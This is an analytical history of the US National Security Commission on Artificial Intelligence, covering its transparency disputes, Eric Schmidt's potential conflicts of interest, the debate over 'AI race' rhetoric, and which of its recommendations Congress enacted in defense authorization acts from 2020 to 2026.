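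The Commission defended its conduct in the *Preface* to its final report. It had streamed five public meetings online, about 15 hours in total, released more than 2,500 pages in response to records requests and posted 700 pages of drafts for comment. That is a good record for its second year, but the commissioners did much of this under a law that the government had argued in court did not apply to them. Schmidt and his colleagues told Congress in March 2021 that they had worked transparently "over the past two years", which is hard to defend for the first year. EPIC and the government settled the case in July 2021, three months before the Commission closed (EPIC, 2021).

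### Schmidt's investments and his trip to China

Schmidt, the chairman Thornberry had appointed, had large interests in the industry. In 2022 the business news network CNBC reported that he had invested in AI companies while he led the Commission. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rule.

That finding answers the charge of illegality but does not settle whether the arrangement was wise. The Commission wanted the government to spend far more on AI and recommended strengthening American companies by "creating markets for AI". An investor in AI startups stood to gain from such policies. But Congress knew when it set up the Commission that people with current experience of the industry would have stakes in it, and all 15 commissioners, including former officials and scientists, endorsed the final report. The advice was also so broad that any part of it would be hard to trace to a particular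 investment. Fuller public disclosure at the time would have let readers judge the arrangement.

Emails about a trip Schmidt made to China in 2019 raised a different concern, about his contacts there. These were a fair subject for scrutiny, because that November his Commission called China "our most serious strategic competitor". But a visit is weak evidence of divided loyalty. The commissioners had written that the United States might lose sight of Chinese advances if it cut off contact, and Schmidt signed a final report that was tougher on China than the interim one.

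### The language of a race

Some researchers objected to the very idea of an AI race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be harmful even if no race was under way, because it could make governments less willing to cooperate and push developers to cut corners on safety. Scharre, who had testified to Thornberry's committee in January 2018, made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019. He thought the greater danger was that countries afraid of falling behind would rush unsafe systems into use. Both pieces appeared before the Commission's final report, but their argument applies directly to it.

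Schmidt and Work, by contrast, wrote that "we should embrace the AI competition" because it would speed up innovation. They wanted countries to work together on projects such as vaccines, but insisted that the United States had to win the contest with China. The commissioners also argued that delay was risky, because human operators could not keep up with cyberattacks or drone swarms that moved at machine speed, and a military without AI would be exposed. In 2019 they had written that failing to develop AI raised as many ethical problems as using it, since better weapons might spare soldiers and civilians.

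On safety, the commissioners replied that haste would defeat its own purpose, because commanders would not use AI systems that failed often or behaved unpredictably, and Congress would not pay for them. They shared some common ground with Scharre. At a panel that CNAS (2021) held in the week of the final report, he mentioned that he and a colleague had just published a study of confidence-building measures, steps that rivals take to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. The commissioners hoped that talks with Russia and China would lead to similar measures.

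The reply works best for systems whose failures show up early, in tests or routine use. It is weaker for a system that performs well until a crisis, when a government that believes it is losing a race may accept the risk. The commissioners themselves had warned in 2019 that some countries might lower their safety standards to field AI sooner. They expected American procedures to prevent this at home, yet they gave the Pentagon four years to become ready for AI warfare while asking it to invent the tests that would show whether the systems were safe.

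## What Congress adopted, 2020 to 2026

Congress adopted many of the Commission's recommendations in the defense act for fiscal 2021. It named the act after Thornberry, who was retiring after two years as the House committee's ranking member. President Trump vetoed the act in December 2020. The House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 on December 28, and the Senate did so by 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021, according to LexBlog. Thornberry left office two days later.

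In House Armed Services Republicans' *FY21 NDAA* (2020), a summary dated December 3, staff from Thornberry's own party wrote that the act adopted "many" of the Commission's recommendations, but they did not connect him with those recommendations. They credited him by name with the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, a $2.2 billion effort to strengthen American forces and allies against China, and with reforms to help military families. They also listed a presidential assessment of how to deter Chinese industrial espionage and large-scale cyber theft, a provision that recalls his June 2018 hearing.

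### From the Commission's drafts to the act

Two members of Thornberry's old committee brought the Commission's ideas into the House bill. On July 1, 2020, Langevin offered an amendment labeled "NSCAI Recommendations for NDAA", and Stefanik offered a second package of the Commission's proposals. The House Armed Services Committee (2020) published both texts under the file names NSCAI_02A and NSCAI_02B, which suggest that the staff divided one set of proposals between a Democrat and a Republican.

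Langevin's five-section package proposed a steering committee on emerging technology, training for the personnel staff who hire programmers, and unclassified workspaces for recruits awaiting security clearances. He also wanted the Pentagon to judge some technical applicants by samples of their work, and to reward employees who took online AI courses on their own time. The reward could be a 24-hour pass for a soldier or up to eight hours of leave for a civilian.

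Stefanik proposed four sections. Three covered part-time Pentagon research jobs for professors and students, a national strategy for microelectronics, and more staff exchanges with AI companies. The fourth ordered a study of whether the Pentagon could ensure that the AI it bought was "ethically and responsibly developed".

At least five of these nine sections became law in some form. Four appear in the table below, with other AI and chip provisions of the same act. The fifth concerned staff exchanges, which WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021) lists among the adopted proposals.

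| Section of the fiscal 2021 act | What Congress enacted | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| 232 | The head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center reports to the deputy secretary of defense | The Commission had asked for a direct line to the secretary |
| 235 | A study of whether the Pentagon can buy ethically developed AI | Stefanik's Commission package |
| 236 | Permission to create a steering committee on emerging technology | Langevin's Commission package |
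| 247 | A trial of judging technical applicants by their portfolios | Langevin's Commission package |
| 248 | A trial of self-directed training in advanced technologies | Langevin's Commission package |
| 5106 | A task force to plan a National AI Research Resource | The Commission and Stanford University, among others |
| 5101–5105 | A National AI Initiative with a White House office | Earlier bills |
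| 5301 | A framework for managing the risks of AI | The same initiative |
| 9902 | Grants for building chip factories | Separate bills of June 2020 |

Congress weakened some of the proposals. Langevin had made the training rewards a permanent duty of the secretary, but AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 248*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws, describes a pilot program that ended on October 1, 2024. The portfolio scheme was a pilot from the start, and AGORA's page on section 247 shows that the scheme kept Langevin's plan to measure managers' satisfaction with the people they hired.

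The change to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center fell short of the Commission's request. Under the enacted text in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), the center's director would report to the deputy secretary for two years, and the deputy could then extend the arrangement. Credit for the change is hard to assign. The commissioners had raised the idea in March, but the subcommittee's draft already had sections on the center before Langevin and Stefanik offered their amendments, according to a document at the National Security Archive.

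Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told WIRED that an "extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" had been writing legislation that could bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. The five sections traceable to the two packages give her criticism limited support, since they mostly concern training, hiring and organization. Two other sections of the act fit it better, because companies that sold AI stood to gain from them. In section 232, Congress added the word "acquire" to the Pentagon's AI mission and emphasized buying mature technology. In section 234, it told the department to try commercially available systems on at least five management tasks, such as auditing and personnel.

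### Ideas that were already before Congress

The largest AI measure in the act, the National AI Initiative, originated outside the Commission. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, offered it as a separate amendment on July 1. It built on earlier bills, including S. 1558, which Senator Martin Heinrich had introduced in May 2019, six months before the Commission's first full assessment. Warner had tried to appoint Heinrich to the Commission.

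The initiative covered civilian agencies as well as the military. *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, lists a White House office, a committee to coordinate federal research, an outside advisory committee and a network of research institutes. Congress also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) two years to write a framework for judging whether AI systems were trustworthy. Congress had already acted when the commissioners advised, two months after the act became law, that NIST should develop measures of reliability.

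The National AI Research Resource has a more mixed origin. The Commission drafted a section on it in March 2020, but Stanford HAI also claimed "a leading role" in shaping the legislation. Congress accepted the planning stage but left out the five-year pilot that was to follow in the Commission's draft. It created a task force with four members from government, four from universities and four from private organizations, and asked it how to run and pay for a shared computing service. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024.

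Subsidies for chip factories had other sponsors. Members of both parties introduced bills for them in June 2020, and section 9902 of the Thornberry act authorized the grants but did not fund them. In her package, Stefanik instead proposed that a panel of agency heads write a microelectronics strategy and consider joint export controls with allies on the machines that make advanced chips.

When the commissioners called for about $35 billion in March 2021, they were urging Congress to fund a program it had already approved. Congress did so in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion in manufacturing incentives. The Commission added a national security argument and prominent advocates to a policy it did not originate. The chip shortage of 2021 gave lawmakers a reason to act that did not depend on the Commission's work.

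### The steering committee

The steering committee changed considerably between the commissioners' recommendation and the start of its work. In March 2020 they proposed putting the second-ranking officials of the Pentagon, the uniformed military and the intelligence community jointly in charge, so that the military and the intelligence agencies would plan for new technology together under people senior enough to settle disputes.

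Langevin's text created the committee outright, with the words "There is established". But he replaced the intelligence deputy with a Pentagon official, the under secretary for intelligence and security, probably because the intelligence director's office was outside his committee's jurisdiction. Schmidt, Work and two other commissioners then argued before Langevin's subcommittee for a senior committee, as Inside Defense reported. They submitted their joint testimony, *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), on September 17, eleven weeks after Langevin offered his amendment, when the proposal was already before the House.

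House and Senate negotiators made the committee optional by writing in Section 236 that the secretary of defense "may establish" it. They named seven Pentagon officials as members but no chair. The committee would write a strategy for keeping the military's technological superiority, assess what adversaries were developing, and recommend changes to existing weapons programs and to the guidance that shapes the Pentagon's budget. The section would expire on October 1, 2024.

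A year later Congress brought back the Commission's design. Section 216 of the fiscal 2022 NDAA, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 216*, put the three officials from the March 2020 proposal in charge, extended the committee's work to the intelligence agencies, and moved the expiry date to October 1, 2025. But Congress kept the permissive "may" and required the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence to act jointly.

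The commissioners got the structure they wanted on the second attempt, but the law never required any official to put it into practice. Neither version of the section required the committee to report to Congress, although the Thornberry act required yearly reports from a new board of advisers for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The statute is therefore weak evidence that the steering committee's members met or changed any budget.

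In December 2025, two months after the section's expiry date, Congress passed a fiscal 2026 NDAA that ordered the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee covers AI more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence, which the commissioners had set aside in 2019. Unlike the earlier committee, it is mandatory. The two are alike in form, but that alone does not prove that lawmakers took the idea from the Commission.

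### How much became law

The commissioners particularly targeted the next NDAA in the six months after their final report, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. Langevin and Stefanik again sponsored the commission's proposals. The House committee adopted 11 of their amendments by voice vote, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. Committee approval is only an early step and does not show that the amendments became law.

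At the 2023 event with Gallagher, Schmidt said that a friend who had written a doctoral thesis on commissions told him most of them failed because people admired the report and then nothing happened. Schmidt therefore aimed for the NDAA, and he credited Bajraktari with the idea of drafting the legislation for Congress. He said that "something like two-thirds" of what they drafted was now in the NDAA, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies transcript.

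The Commission had earlier counted 19 of its recommendations in the December 2020 bill. That count can't confirm or refute Schmidt's, because he was counting draft legislation over several years, not recommendations in a single bill. Some of the Commission's advice was for the president or the Pentagon and needed no legislation. Both figures also come from people with an interest in showing that the Commission succeeded.

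The two packages of July 2020 allow a rough check of Schmidt's two-thirds estimate. At least five of their nine sections, or 56 percent, reached the final act, and a closer comparison of the texts might raise the share. But two influential members had already agreed to sponsor the packages, so these sections probably did better than the Commission's drafts as a whole. Schmidt's figure is plausible as a loose estimate, but it counts a section worded "may establish" the same as one worded "shall", and a training pilot the same as a major research program.

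Such counts are uncertain, as another commission's record shows. FDD (2020) reported that Congress was about to use the same fiscal 2021 act to adopt 25 of the 52 legislative recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Gallagher co-chaired. The House committee's Republicans put the number at 17 that same month. FDD regarded its count, slightly under half, as a sign of "an extraordinary degree of receptiveness among lawmakers". By that standard the AI Commission probably did well, but a count that mixes full and partial adoption can't show how well.

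### What Congress left out

Congress was least willing to adopt the commissioners' most expensive and politically difficult ideas. It never approached their target for research spending, and it did not build their Digital Service Academy, modeled on the five military service academies, according to ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats*. In the fiscal 2023 NDAA, lawmakers used a similar name, the Cyber and Digital Service Academy, for a Pentagon program that pays for students to attend existing colleges in return for later service. The program meets part of the same need at much lower cost.

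High-skilled immigration reform came closer to passing. In February 2022 the House voted to exempt many foreigners with doctorates in science and engineering from the limits on green cards, but negotiators left the exemption out of the CHIPS and Science Act. In 2023 Schmidt still described immigration reform as unfinished business. He considered the talent shortage the main problem the Commission had uncovered, and rated progress on it "OK, not great".

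Congress also did not create the Technology Competitiveness Council that the commissioners wanted under the vice president. The White House office for the National AI Initiative was a partial substitute. Its job was to coordinate AI research and act as a point of contact, whereas the council would have set national strategy across several technologies.

Committee jurisdiction explains much of this pattern. The armed services committees could change the Pentagon's hiring rules or reporting lines largely on their own. Immigration belonged to other committees, and research money had to come through appropriations bills. The defense act could include measures from outside the Pentagon, as it did with the AI initiative and the chip grants, but these already had their own sponsors and wide support.

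### After the Commission

The Commission closed on October 1, 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private organization funded through his family's foundation. Bajraktari became its chief executive, and much of the Commission's staff moved with him. Schmidt modeled SCSP on a project, set up by Nelson Rockefeller in 1956 and led by Henry Kissinger, that proposed national priorities for the Cold War. SCSP covered other technologies as well as AI and organized its work into panels on subjects such as defense, intelligence and the economy.

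The new organization stayed in contact with Congress, and Bajraktari said in 2023 that he still handled many requests from congressional offices about bills that had not passed. Schmidt saw former staff members as another source of influence, because those who took government jobs became "your emissaries". He compared this to a business that gets one of its own people hired by a potential customer. His candid comparison shows how a commission can keep its influence after its mandate ends, and why critics worried about who had paid for the work. A private foundation's project also has no duty to open its meetings and records, as the Commission eventually had to do because it was a federal body.

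Thornberry joined the board of advisers of SCSP, which was led by the man he had appointed to the Commission in 2018. He was still listed on the board in December 2024, alongside Work, the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy and Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser. The role suggests that he supported SCSP's general aims, but not that he agreed with any particular proposal in its publications. His own public record on AI remains thin.

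Congress also used the Commission as a model in section 1091 of the fiscal 2022 NDAA, which created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to review advances in the field and their effect on national security (*Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report*, 2023). Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) called this the most consequential technology provision in the act and said the new body's duties mirrored those of the "successful" AI Commission (CNAS, 2021).

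Schmidt joined this commission too, along with a former staff director of the House Armed Services Committee. Unlike the AI Commission, it has sitting members of Congress, including its chairman, Senator Todd Young of Indiana, and Ro Khanna. Khanna had questioned Thornberry's witnesses in January 2018. Gallagher had thought the four serving legislators on his cybersecurity commission were an asset because they could promote its advice from inside Congress.

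The biotechnology commissioners published their main report in April 2025. They asked for at least $15 billion over five years and argued that the United States had to innovate faster and slow China down. By September, members of Congress had introduced about half of the recommendations as bills, and in December Congress put more than a dozen of them into the fiscal 2026 NDAA.
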